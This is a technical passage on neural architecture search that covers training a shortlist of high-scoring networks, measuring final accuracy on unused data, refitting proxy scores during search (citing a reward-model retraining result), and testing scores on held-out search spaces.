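### Fresh training checks and held-out spaces

Training a shortlist instead of only the top-scoring network improves the expected result with both normal and heavy-tailed errors, and makes the search much less vulnerable to a bad score. Suppose a searcher scores 10,000 networks, fully trains the ten with the highest scores and keeps the most accurate. If training measures quality exactly, the expected quality of the final choice rises from 2.7 to about 3.5 with normal errors. With heavy-tailed errors it rises from 0.03 to about 1.6, because even ten nearly random networks usually include a good one.

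The final accuracy figure should come from data not used to choose the network. The accuracy that put a network first on the shortlist is the highest of several noisy measurements, so it is probably too high.

New measurements can also improve the score during a search. Gao and colleagues calculated that, in reinforcement learning, collecting new labels and retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced stages would raise final quality by βd × log k. Going from one stage to four would therefore help as much as going from four to 16. They derived this from their fitted curve and did not test it. The formula also implies that retraining corrects extremal errors but not regressional ones. In architecture search, ZAPS similarly refits its prediction models after each batch of trained networks.

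Held-out search spaces test the score itself. Researchers have compared so many scores on NAS-Bench-201 that a high correlation there is partly due to selection. A better test is to fix every detail of the score before applying it to a space that was not used to design it, as Lai and colleagues did with their frozen programs. The space should resemble the one where people will use the score, since in the QuaNAS experiments, scores that beat random search on images did worse than it on text. The space also stops being held out once researchers use it to choose between scores.
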